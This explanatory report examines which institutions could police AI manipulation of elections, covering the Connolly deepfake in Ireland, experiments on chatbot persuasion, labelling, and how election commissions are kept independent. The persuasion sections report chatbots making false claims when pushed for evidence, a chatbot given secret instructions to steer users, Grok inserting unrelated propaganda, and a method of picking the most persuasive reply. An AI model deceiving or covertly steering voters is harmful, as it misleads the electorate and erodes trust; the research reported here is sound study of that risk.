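# Which Institutions Should Police AI Manipulation of Elections

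## The kinds of AI manipulation and the bodies that could police them

AI manipulation of elections is the use of artificial intelligence to mislead voters or to influence their votes by hidden means. It includes fabricated videos of candidates, made-up rules about how to vote, and social media accounts that pose as citizens but post text written by software. The bodies with some claim to police it are the commissions and courts that oversee voting, regulators of media, data and online platforms, the police, and the companies whose products make or carry the material. They differ in what they can see, how fast they can act and who can overrule them. In October 2025, several of them had to deal with the same video.

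### The Connolly video

Days before Ireland's presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video made to look like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. According to EDMO Ireland, the Irish hub of an EU-backed network of disinformation researchers, it appeared late on the Tuesday before the vote, after a televised debate. In the video, a copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn, and a copy of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would take office the next day. None of this had happened, and Connolly won the election. Specialists call such a clip a deepfake, meaning synthetic content (content that AI made or substantially altered)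 that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

Reports differ on how long the video stayed up. The Irish Times reported in *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) that it was up for almost 12 hours and got almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, and that Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account after a query from another newspaper. Art O'Leary, chief executive of Ireland's electoral commission, told the Irish Examiner, for *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*, that his staff reported the video to Meta before midnight and that the account was down by four in the morning. He later told a parliamentary committee that they had caught it "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The first two reports are consistent only if the video went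 up on Tuesday afternoon, in which case the commission did not catch it within minutes.

Copies of the video stayed online after the account was gone. A YouTube channel with similar videos was still running on Wednesday morning, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reported an audience in the tens of thousands on both Facebook and X. O'Leary acknowledged that the video remained online, The Irish Times reported in *AI likely to be used to organise and undermine next general election* (2025).

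The commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, could ask for removal but could not order it. Parliament had written stronger powers into the Electoral Reform Act 2022. Part 5 obliges platforms to notify the commission of disinformation and misinformation, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. But the government told parliament that all of the new commission's functions were in force except those in Parts 4 and 5 (Oireachtas, 2023). Concerns at the European Commission then delayed these powers. The Irish Examiner's *Electoral disinformation powers unlikely to be in place for presidential election* reported that they would probably not be in force in time for the presidential election, and they were not. The staff instead used the reporting channels that social media companies open to selected bodies, according to Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report* (2026).

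Jeremy Godfrey, chairperson of the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, told the committee that the regulator checks whether platforms acted appropriately but does not ask for takedowns. It sends its evaluation to the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Weeks after the vote, the regulator was still evaluating. Connolly lodged a formal complaint with the electoral commission, but a lawyer quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025) called legal action over such videos "a challenge" under Irish law.

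The removals before polling day were made under the companies' own rules. Meta took down the Facebook account, and RTÉ reported that YouTube had terminated the channel. Both companies cited their bans on impersonation, and both could have chosen not to act. O'Leary warns that in other cases the companies "maybe won't be as co-operative".

### Five different problems

The Connolly video combined two wrongs that can occur separately, the first of which was making a candidate appear to say things she had not said. A deepfake of a candidate harms an identifiable person, who can complain or go on television and deny it. Most deepfakes are cruder than this one. In *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, O'Brien and Culloty (2026) describe monitoring the campaign for EDMO Ireland. They reported 26 AI-generated items to the platforms, most of them of poor quality. The platforms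 acted on 13, but Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of those reported to them. Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, ordered Meta in September 2026 to remove two deepfakes, one of them of a British Labour politician, and criticised its protections against misleading AI content.

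The other wrong was telling voters that there was no election. False information about voting itself harms the whole electorate, and it is usually easier to check because it concerns plain facts, such as whether there is a vote on Friday. It need not involve a candidate. Another fake bulletin from the same source had an RTÉ presenter announcing that 56% of the ballots coming in were spoilt. Before the 2024 general election, the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok had approved an advert telling people they needed proof of Covid vaccination to vote.

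That advert is also an example of a third problem, paid political messages that hide who paid for them or the fact that AI made them. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political adverts to carry a label and disclose who paid and where the money came from. In Ireland, the electoral commission, the media regulator and the Data Protection Commission share responsibility for these rules. Meta banned political adverts in 2025, but The Irish Times found politicians' adverts still running the following September (*Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year*, 2026). Meta rejects such adverts when someone points them out.

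Covert networks are harder to spot. One operator controls many accounts that pose as unconnected people, and a language model can write something different for each. The Connolly fakes came from a smaller operation, a group that had been posting AI videos for weeks under an imitation news brand. O'Leary worries about "an army of chatbots" producing thousands of items within minutes or hours. The posts in such a network deceive readers about who is speaking, even if none of them is false.

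Chatbots raise the least familiar problem. A voter who asks an assistant where the parties stand on housing may get an answer that leans one way, or a full answer about one party and a refusal about another. The conversation is private, and every sentence may be accurate. Something similar may already have happened in social media feeds. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, said in October 2026 that his organisation thought it had detected "algorithmic bias" at election time, meaning a feed that promotes one political viewpoint and suppresses another. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that he named no network, so the claim is hard to assess. He also said that UK law offers no remedy.

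### Why persuasion and deception differ

Deception gives a voter a false belief, such as that Connolly had quit or that an account belongs to a neighbour. Persuasion changes a voter's views or vote, and may use only true statements. AI can do both, and experimenters have begun to measure how well it persuades. The two often occur together, but a supervisor has to treat them differently.

In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of 409 laws and policies on online falsehood, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) sort harmful information by truth and intent. Misinformation is a false claim passed on without malice, disinformation is a false claim spread to deceive, and mal-information is genuine information used to harm, as in harassment. They leave the fourth box of their grid, for true and well-meant information, empty because ordinary speech belongs there. A chatbot that persuades a million people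 with accurate arguments would fall into that box. Any fault would lie in its scale, secrecy or one-sidedness, which a regulator who checks only for false claims would miss.

An official can police deception by comparing a claim with a fact, but there is no such test for persuasion. Campaigning is persuasion, and an official who decides that some arguments work too well becomes a participant in the campaign. Rangarajan draws a similar line, and thinks his commission should concentrate on statements that could undermine the running of the election, like the Connolly fake, rather than referee candidates' rival claims.

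That limit seems right for an election commission, though it excludes many unclear cases. O'Brien and Culloty flagged 85 items as electoral disinformation, and the platforms acted on 13 of them. The 85 included false claims about the legality of the nomination process, which mix a checkable error with a political grievance that people are entitled to hold.

Rules on persuasion are safer when they regulate systems rather than individual statements. Regulators can require disclosure of who is speaking, or check whether a product treats parties alike. The Digital Services Act already takes this approach. It requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates for elections, but does not regulate individual posts.

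### Who could do the policing

An election authority is any public body that runs elections or enforces election law. Some are election commissions, which can be independent of the executive or under its control. Others are electoral courts, which judge election disputes and, in some countries such as Brazil, also run the vote. Because they are courts, their orders have judicial force.

Platform regulators, which supervise online services, include the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, Ofcom in the UK, and Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which also regulates the media. Data protection authorities regulate the use of personal information, and therefore much of voter targeting. AI regulators would supervise the makers of the models, but not every country has one. As of mid-2025, the UK had left this job to its existing regulators (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing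 to Tomorrow*, 2025).

Police and prosecutors pursue the people behind a fake. Security agencies look for involvement by foreign states, and EU members share warnings through a Rapid Alert System run by the EU's diplomatic service. Social media platforms and the companies that make AI models can delete content or change a product without anyone's permission.

| Problem | Where the wrong lies | Bodies whose remit comes closest |
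|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of candidates | A false picture of a real person | Companies, electoral courts, police and prosecutors |
| False information about voting | A false claim about the vote's rules, timing or results | Election commissions, electoral courts, companies |
| Undisclosed AI advertising | A hidden payer or a hidden use of AI | Election commissions, media regulators, data protection authorities |
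| Covert networks of AI-run accounts | A false identity behind the message | Companies, platform regulators, security agencies |
| Chatbots that steer or unequally serve voters | Lopsided treatment, perhaps without a false statement | AI regulators, platform regulators, companies |

### What makes a supervisor credible

A remit is only a start. Six tests matter: independence, ability to see, speed, legal power, technical skill, and answerability for mistakes.

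Independence means that no government, party or regulated company can steer the decision. The Irish commission is independent by statute, although legal protection does not guarantee independence in practice. Independence is also difficult for companies because they judge material that earns money. YouTube declined to act on any of the 13 disinformation items that O'Brien and Culloty reported to it, and nine of those were on accounts whose creators earned revenue from their videos.

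Companies can see far more than outside monitors can. Monitors could not look into closed Facebook groups without joining them, and they struggled to find communities they did not already know about. O'Brien and Culloty call their own monitoring "inevitably incomplete".

Rangarajan works to a three-hour limit, roughly the time a post needs to go viral, and his commission has piloted a system for warning candidates within that time. Finding the maker of a deepfake takes weeks or months, if it is possible at all. Even three hours can be too long. At 5pm on polling day in the 2024 local elections, an anonymous TikTok account posted a clip in which Helen McEntee, then justice minister, appeared to offer citizenship by email "from today". The footage was genuine but dated from 2021, according to the Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy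 worldwide* (2025). Two days later, someone went to a police station to report McEntee for election fraud.

The main legal power is the removal order, a binding instruction to take content down or make it unavailable. Some evidence suggests that law changes how companies behave. Irish law forbids people to share pictures of their marked ballots before the polls close, and the platforms removed or geographically blocked all 49 such items that O'Brien and Culloty reported. They did the same for just 13 of the 85 items reported as disinformation, where the researchers could appeal only to the platforms' own rules. The comparison is rough because a photograph of a ballot paper is much easier to recognise than a false claim about constitutional law.

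Technical skill means being able to tell a fake recording from a real one and understanding how a feed or a chatbot works. EDMO Ireland had an analyst trained in digital forensics check each item and used detection software as a second check. An Coimisiún Toghcháin had 40 staff at the end of 2025, who also had to oversee electoral registers and register political parties. Rangarajan doubts that his own commission is the right body for large-scale monitoring and thinks "others could do it better".

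Any supervisor will sometimes make mistakes. It might remove satire, or a genuine recording that a candidate would prefer to call fake. To be accountable, it has to give reasons for its decisions, and someone else has to be able to reverse them. The companies do this badly. O'Brien and Culloty reported five TikTok posts that made much the same false claim, that the Irish government had banned candidates from running. TikTok removed one, left the other four up, and could not explain why it had treated them differently.

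No body is likely to pass all six tests, partly because some of them conflict. Ireland's dormant law shows how legal power can conflict with answerability. On the night of the Connolly video, the Irish commission had no power to make Meta act. If it had been able to order political content removed, it could have dealt with the video, but it could also have decided, in the middle of a campaign, which political claims were false. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL 2022) objected to the removal powers for their possible effect on "the free expression of political opinions". This worry is serious, as Abbas and colleagues record that judges in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let officials determine the truth. Safeguards such as a hearing or a court's approval would help, but they take time while a fake spreads, and a candidate who wins an appeal after polling day gains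 nothing from it.

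## What AI persuasion does to voters

How much power a supervisor needs depends partly on how much AI can change voters' opinions. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly by having them chat with a language model instructed to persuade them. These chats often move opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, more than most campaign methods do. But when researchers tested AI persuasion in 2026 on people using a chatbot for their own purposes, the effect was close to zero.

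### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Participants explained their preference in writing, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates, and then rated their preference again. Nature published the results in December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* put the figure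 at more than two.

The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The chatbots moved opposition voters in both countries by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, and fewer had a settled view on psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI persuasion is a bigger concern in referendums and in contests between little-known candidates than in a presidential race.

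According to Rand, cited in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about 10% of the Canadian and Polish participants and 4% of the Americans gave researchers a different voting intention after a chat. Neither these answers nor shifts on a rating scale show how participants actually voted. Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, notes that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. For comparison, it estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

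### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published in Science at the same time, examined what makes chatbots persuasive. It reports three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

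Larger models and messages tailored to each voter increased persuasion less than commonly feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect, a real but modest gain. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found that messages GPT-4 wrote for individual readers persuaded no better than generic ones.

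In the British experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction, but the British experiments were far larger.

The biggest gains came from how the researchers instructed and trained the models. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Instructions based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one with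 the highest predicted effect. This raised a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a chatbot this persuasive without help from a leading AI company.

The successful methods all put many factual claims into a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts, the chatbots became far less persuasive.

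### More persuasive, less accurate

Many of those extra claims were wrong. Across all the 2025 British experiments, a fact-checking model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the previous one and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that such a combination would move opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed.

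The models' false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the source of their persuasiveness. When the researchers told one large model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims persuaded better once they accounted for the total number of claims. Rand's explanation, in Scientific American, is that a model under pressure to keep producing evidence eventually runs out of accurate claims and starts making things up.

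In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told both to stick to the facts. A rule against false statements would therefore affect chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates more, even if officials enforced it neutrally.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

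These findings do not show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, comparing newer models with human persuaders in four experiments. The 6,923 participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

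| Human persuaders | Movement in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the researchers had to slow the AI down to close it. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. A campaign could still run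 thousands of copies of a slowed-down model, each as good as a champion debater.

In the last experiment, AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. AI increased the average gift by 21p, and the canvassers by 7p. This is the best evidence that AI can change behaviour as well as survey answers, although giving away a few pence is very different from changing one's vote. The canvassers also had to type their appeals, and they may do better on a doorstep.

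When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than the same conversation months earlier, and it leaves a supervisor less time to respond.

Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up, so voters cannot be relied on to screen out a chatbot's errors.

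### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these experiments share a weakness. The researchers paid people to sit through a political argument, but real campaigns rarely get ten minutes of anyone's attention. Another worry is that a company could quietly adjust its chatbot to favour one side. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed because the insertions were so clumsy, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

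Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested subtle AI persuasion. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only in passing and when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

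The researchers then treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the researchers devised this comparison only after seeing the data. On their main measure, which combined three questions, the open conversation also had a much larger effect, about ten times that of the hidden campaign.

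Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to present its argument. After five weeks, only a third of the target group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never saw the message. Even the people who did see it barely changed their views. A typical conversation included 54 words on basic income when the argument was hidden, compared with 212 when it was open.

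The comparison probably overstates the open conversation's advantage somewhat. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas someone in the hidden group might have read the last argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose chatbot had an opportunity to persuade them in the previous 24 hours, the hidden effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open one. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this larger effect as causal, since these people may differ from the rest.

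Users of the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that altered its chatbot more strongly would persuade users more, but it would be easier to catch and might lose customers.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to elections. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so their opinions of a well-known candidate should be harder to shift. Participants also had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than normal use would. But the researchers deliberately gave the chatbot mild instructions and did not train it to persuade, as a determined company could. For now, people rarely discuss voting with chatbots. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude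 concerned elections or voting. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, so even 0.5% is a lot of conversations, and a one-point shift can decide a close race.

### Deepfakes and labels

There is less evidence on deepfakes, and most of it concerns images and video that people see in passing. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites research by Dobber and colleagues in which a deepfake lowered viewers' opinion of the politician it portrayed badly. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that most deepfakes in that election came from accounts with few followers and reached small audiences. Highly realistic fabrications were rare but drew more engagement than most political categories. A supervisor with limited staff would do better to look for a few convincing fakes than to count every fake.

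Neither kind of study measures the harm that the Connolly video could have caused. Someone who believes that Friday's vote has been cancelled may stay at home without changing their opinion of the candidates, and an experiment that measures opinions on a scale would record no effect.

Labels are the most popular remedy, and they have some effect on belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which a nationally representative sample of British adults rated text as less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label had little effect beyond that, and it made no significant difference whether the text argued for one side or gave both. So the label seems to count against AI text in general, whether it is propaganda or a balanced summary.

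Labels on AI-generated content become a problem when the content is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims accompanying them, as intended. But the labels also made people more doubtful of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made ones. That greater trust in unlabelled content would have made the old footage of Helen McEntee, which was genuine but misleading, more convincing. The same review reports that labels warning that a post may mislead discourage sharing more than labels that only say AI made it, but they require somebody to decide what is misleading.

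A survey experiment shows the label to every participant, so it cannot measure how many people would notice one while scrolling through a feed. Even a label that everyone reads may not make an argument less persuasive. Lin and colleagues told their participants that they were talking to an AI, and according to Nature Asia, participants knew that it would try to persuade them, but many still changed their ratings. In a 2026 review of the evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

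Disclosure may affect campaigns more than it affects voters' opinions. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign contacting voters. In both countries, people found the contact less acceptable and trusted the organisation behind it less when voters would be talking to a chatbot rather than a person. They also disliked open attempts to persuade, whoever made them. They were reacting to a description, not an actual conversation, but the results suggest that a campaign forced to disclose its chatbots would have a reason to use fewer of them or to hide them.

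### What different rules would reach

A ban on false statements would not stop most of this persuasion. It could remove invented claims from a chatbot's arguments, which would help because voters cannot spot them. But most of the claims in these experiments were accurate, and they persuaded about as well as the inaccurate ones. Rand adds that an entirely accurate case can still mislead by what it leaves out. A campaign using a model that avoids false claims could stay within the law and still out-argue its opponents' canvassers. It is not obvious that the law should stop this, since voters who hear more relevant facts may be better informed, and a small party could use the same tools as a rich one. The stronger objection is to persuasion by someone who hides who they are or which side they are on.

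Disclosure rules address that objection. They let a voter decide whether to talk to a party's chatbot at all, and they let journalists and opponents see what it tells people. Vargiu and Nai would also have developers disclose what they trained their models to achieve, which would expose a model built to win arguments. But rules that depend only on whether a person or a machine is speaking are easy to evade. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes apps that write a different post for each of a campaign's supporters, in that supporter's own style, to publish under their own name. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Every account belongs to a real person, so a rule about bots does not apply. Kunst and colleagues propose regulating the organisation that runs the app as a political campaign group that must declare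 itself.

Duties of equal treatment cover a different case, the general-purpose assistant that people take to be neutral. Nobody has announced a campaign, so there may be nothing to disclose, but a supervisor can still compare answers. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so an outside auditor who regularly asks it the same questions could detect a change. The auditor could also check for unequal refusals and for more mistakes on behalf of one side.

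Such a duty makes no sense for a party's own chatbot, which is supposed to be partisan. It also does little about a group that downloads a small model, trains it to persuade and runs it through accounts with invented names. There is no company to audit, and an operator who invents names will not add a label voluntarily, so a supervisor would first have to find the accounts.

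## How election authorities are made independent

A government that could order its opponents' videos removed during a campaign would be tempted to remove genuine ones. Most countries therefore put a body that ministers do not run in charge of elections. Lawmakers designed these bodies to register voters and count ballots, long before deepfakes, but the way they are appointed and funded would also shape their decisions about AI. *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (Cheeseman and Elklit, 2022) calls a commission's independence "an important driver of public perceptions of electoral integrity". Voters who think a commission is partisan may not believe it when it calls a video fake.

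### Three models and a court

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on elections, sorts election authorities into three models. In the independent model, a body outside the executive runs elections and manages its own budget. New Zealand has had such a commission since 2010, and it handles every part of elections except settling disputes. In the governmental model, a ministry or local authorities run the vote, as in Denmark. The mixed model divides the work between the government and a separate body. In the Netherlands, the interior ministry and the municipalities organise the voting, while an Electoral Council registers parties and candidates and determines the final result. The ministry appoints the council's seven members through open recruitment, but takes no part in their decisions.

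The independent model is the most common. In September 2021, 63.7% of countries used it, 20.5% used the governmental model and 13.5% used the mixed one, according to Joseph's *Independence in Electoral Management* (2021). The rest held no national elections. Seventeen countries and territories changed models between 2006 and 2021, all to the independent one. They included Syria and Oman, so the "independent" label is a poor guide to how free a country's elections are.

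Some independent authorities are courts. Several Latin American countries gave elections to judges because the executive had repeatedly undermined them. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has seven members. The Supreme Federal Court supplies three of its own justices, and the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional cases, supplies two of its judges. The president appoints the other two, who are lawyers, from a list that the Supreme Federal Court draws up. (Joseph gives the total as 12, but the appointments described there add up to seven, the number in Brazil's constitution.)

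A Brazilian president therefore cannot win a majority on the electoral court by filling the two seats reserved for lawyers. But presidents also nominate the judges of both higher courts, subject to the Senate's approval, so a party that stays in office for many years gains some influence over all seven seats. Joseph adds that where judges are not already impartial, putting them in charge of elections gives parties another reason to corrupt them.

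### The rules behind the label

Two commissions of the same model can be protected very differently, depending on who appoints their members. Some countries try to keep parties out. Candidates for the three posts on New Zealand's commission must be politically neutral, and a senior justice official, a high court judge and the ombudsman interview them. Other countries include all the main parties so that they can watch each other. Central and Eastern European countries did this after 1989, because the old secret police had recruited so many informers that few citizens had everyone's trust. The UK combines the two approaches. Parties nominate up to four of the Electoral Commission's ten members, and the other six face restrictions on political activity.

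Appointment rules that appear to balance the parties can still favour the government. If every party in parliament gets one seat on the commission, a government has a reason to set up sham parties. In Fiji, a six-member panel appoints the electoral commission, and the prime minister's side can fill four of the panel's places. The opposition can object to a candidate but cannot block one.

The size of the majority needed to appoint election officials also matters for their independence. In the Dominican Republic, a simple majority in the Senate could appoint the electoral board, so one party could take control of it. *La importancia de la gobernanza electoral y la calidad de las elecciones* (Hartlyn, McCoy and Mustillo, 2009), a study of Latin American elections, classifies three of five presidential elections there as flawed or unacceptable. A two-thirds rule usually requires the governing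 party to win some opposition votes, but it failed in Hungary because the ruling coalition held two-thirds of the seats when parliament appointed the election commission. Colombia's congress elects its nine commissioners by proportional representation, which gives smaller parties a better chance of a seat.

A commissioner who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Joseph favours fixed, non-renewable terms that outlast the electoral cycle. New Zealand's commissioners serve for up to five years, while its parliaments last no more than three. Staggered terms also help, because a new government cannot then replace every commissioner at once. Neither measure protects a commissioner whom the government can dismiss early, so Kenya's constitution allows removal only on specific grounds, such as gross misconduct or a serious breach of the law. Governments can also put pressure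 on commissioners by cutting their pay.

A government that controls an election commission's budget has similar leverage. If the money comes in instalments, ministers can delay one until the commission drops a plan they dislike. Canada's election authority, by contrast, draws the money for its legal duties directly from public funds, and asks parliament each year only for additional costs such as temporary staff. Most commissions would probably have to ask for money to pay for forensic analysts and detection software, because these would be new expenses.

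Unless these protections are in the constitution, parliament can change them by ordinary law. In 2014, Canada's parliament reduced the election authority's role in investigating campaign irregularities and limited its head's public statements to voting procedures. Parliament largely reversed these changes in 2018. Under the 2014 rules, the head could have told voters that a video announcing a cancelled election was false, but might not have been allowed to say the same about a false video of a candidate.

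Countries also differ on who can overrule the authority. In parts of Latin America, no other branch of government can review an electoral court's decisions. Brazil allows appeals to the Supreme Federal Court on constitutional points, but three of that court's eleven justices also sit on the electoral court. Elsewhere, ordinary courts hear appeals and can correct a commission that the government controls. *Getting away with foul play* (Birch and Van Ham, 2017) describes a case from the Gambia, where the president chose the commission's members. Before four by-elections in 2005, the commission decided to let people vote with a valid voter's card even if they were missing from the main register. Four opposition leaders sued because this could allow fraud, and the High Court blocked the decision the day before the vote. A court that rules this quickly could deal with a disputed removal order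 before polling day.

### Measuring independence

Rules of this kind give a body formal independence, which means legal protection. De facto independence is the extent to which it actually makes decisions without direction from a government or party. Researchers can assess formal independence from legal texts, and many simply use IDEA's three models. Hartlyn and colleagues built a finer index for Latin America, which gave points if several institutions were involved in appointments and if members' terms outlasted those of the politicians who chose them. Peru got the maximum score of ten, but its election authority still became politicised under President Alberto Fujimori.

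Most researchers rely on expert opinion to measure de facto independence. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks specialists on each country to rate, on a five-point scale from no autonomy to full autonomy, whether the election authority is independent enough of the government to apply the rules impartially. It also asks about capacity, meaning whether the authority has the staff and resources to run a national election well. V-Dem combines the answers using a statistical model that allows for some experts being stricter than others. In the 1,047 elections that Birch and Van Ham studied, experts rated the authority fully impartial in 29% and almost impartial in 31%. In 12%, they thought the government plainly controlled it.

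These ratings are almost unrelated to the formal models. In *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*, Langford, Schiel and Wilson (2022) found a correlation of 0.08 between a country's model and its authority's autonomy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Autonomy was much more strongly correlated with the independence of a country's judges, at 0.78.

V-Dem's method has weaknesses. Its autonomy question mixes freedom from government with impartiality, but a commission could be free of the government and still favour the opposition. The experts who score each authority also know how its elections went, and may give it a lower score because an election was bad. The capacity question is about running a vote, so a country could get the top score without employing anyone who can recognise a deepfake.

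Researchers can instead ask the authorities themselves about their independence, as they did in 2016 and 2017 with 78 organisations in 72 countries (James, Garnett and Campion, 2024, *Academic Research on EMB Independence*). Officials know their own appointment rules and budgets better than outsiders do, but a captured authority is unlikely to admit that it takes orders.

### What predicts clean elections

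Formal independence is not enough to make elections clean. In Birch and Van Ham's data, elections looked cleanest in countries where the government ran them. *Are polarised elections the hardest to deliver* (James and Garnett, 2023) reports that Sarah Birch had earlier found a negative relationship between formal independence and election quality in *Electoral Malpractice* (2011), and that Pippa Norris found no significant relationship in *Why Elections Fail* (2015). In James and Garnett's own ranking of how well countries manage elections, Denmark and Switzerland, where the government runs elections, are in the top five, while Syria, which had switched to the independent model, is among the lowest.

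This does not mean that independent commissions make elections worse. Many countries created one because their elections were already bad, whereas Denmark had little reason to. The Council of Europe's election guidelines likewise call for independent commissions where officials have no long tradition of independence from those in power.

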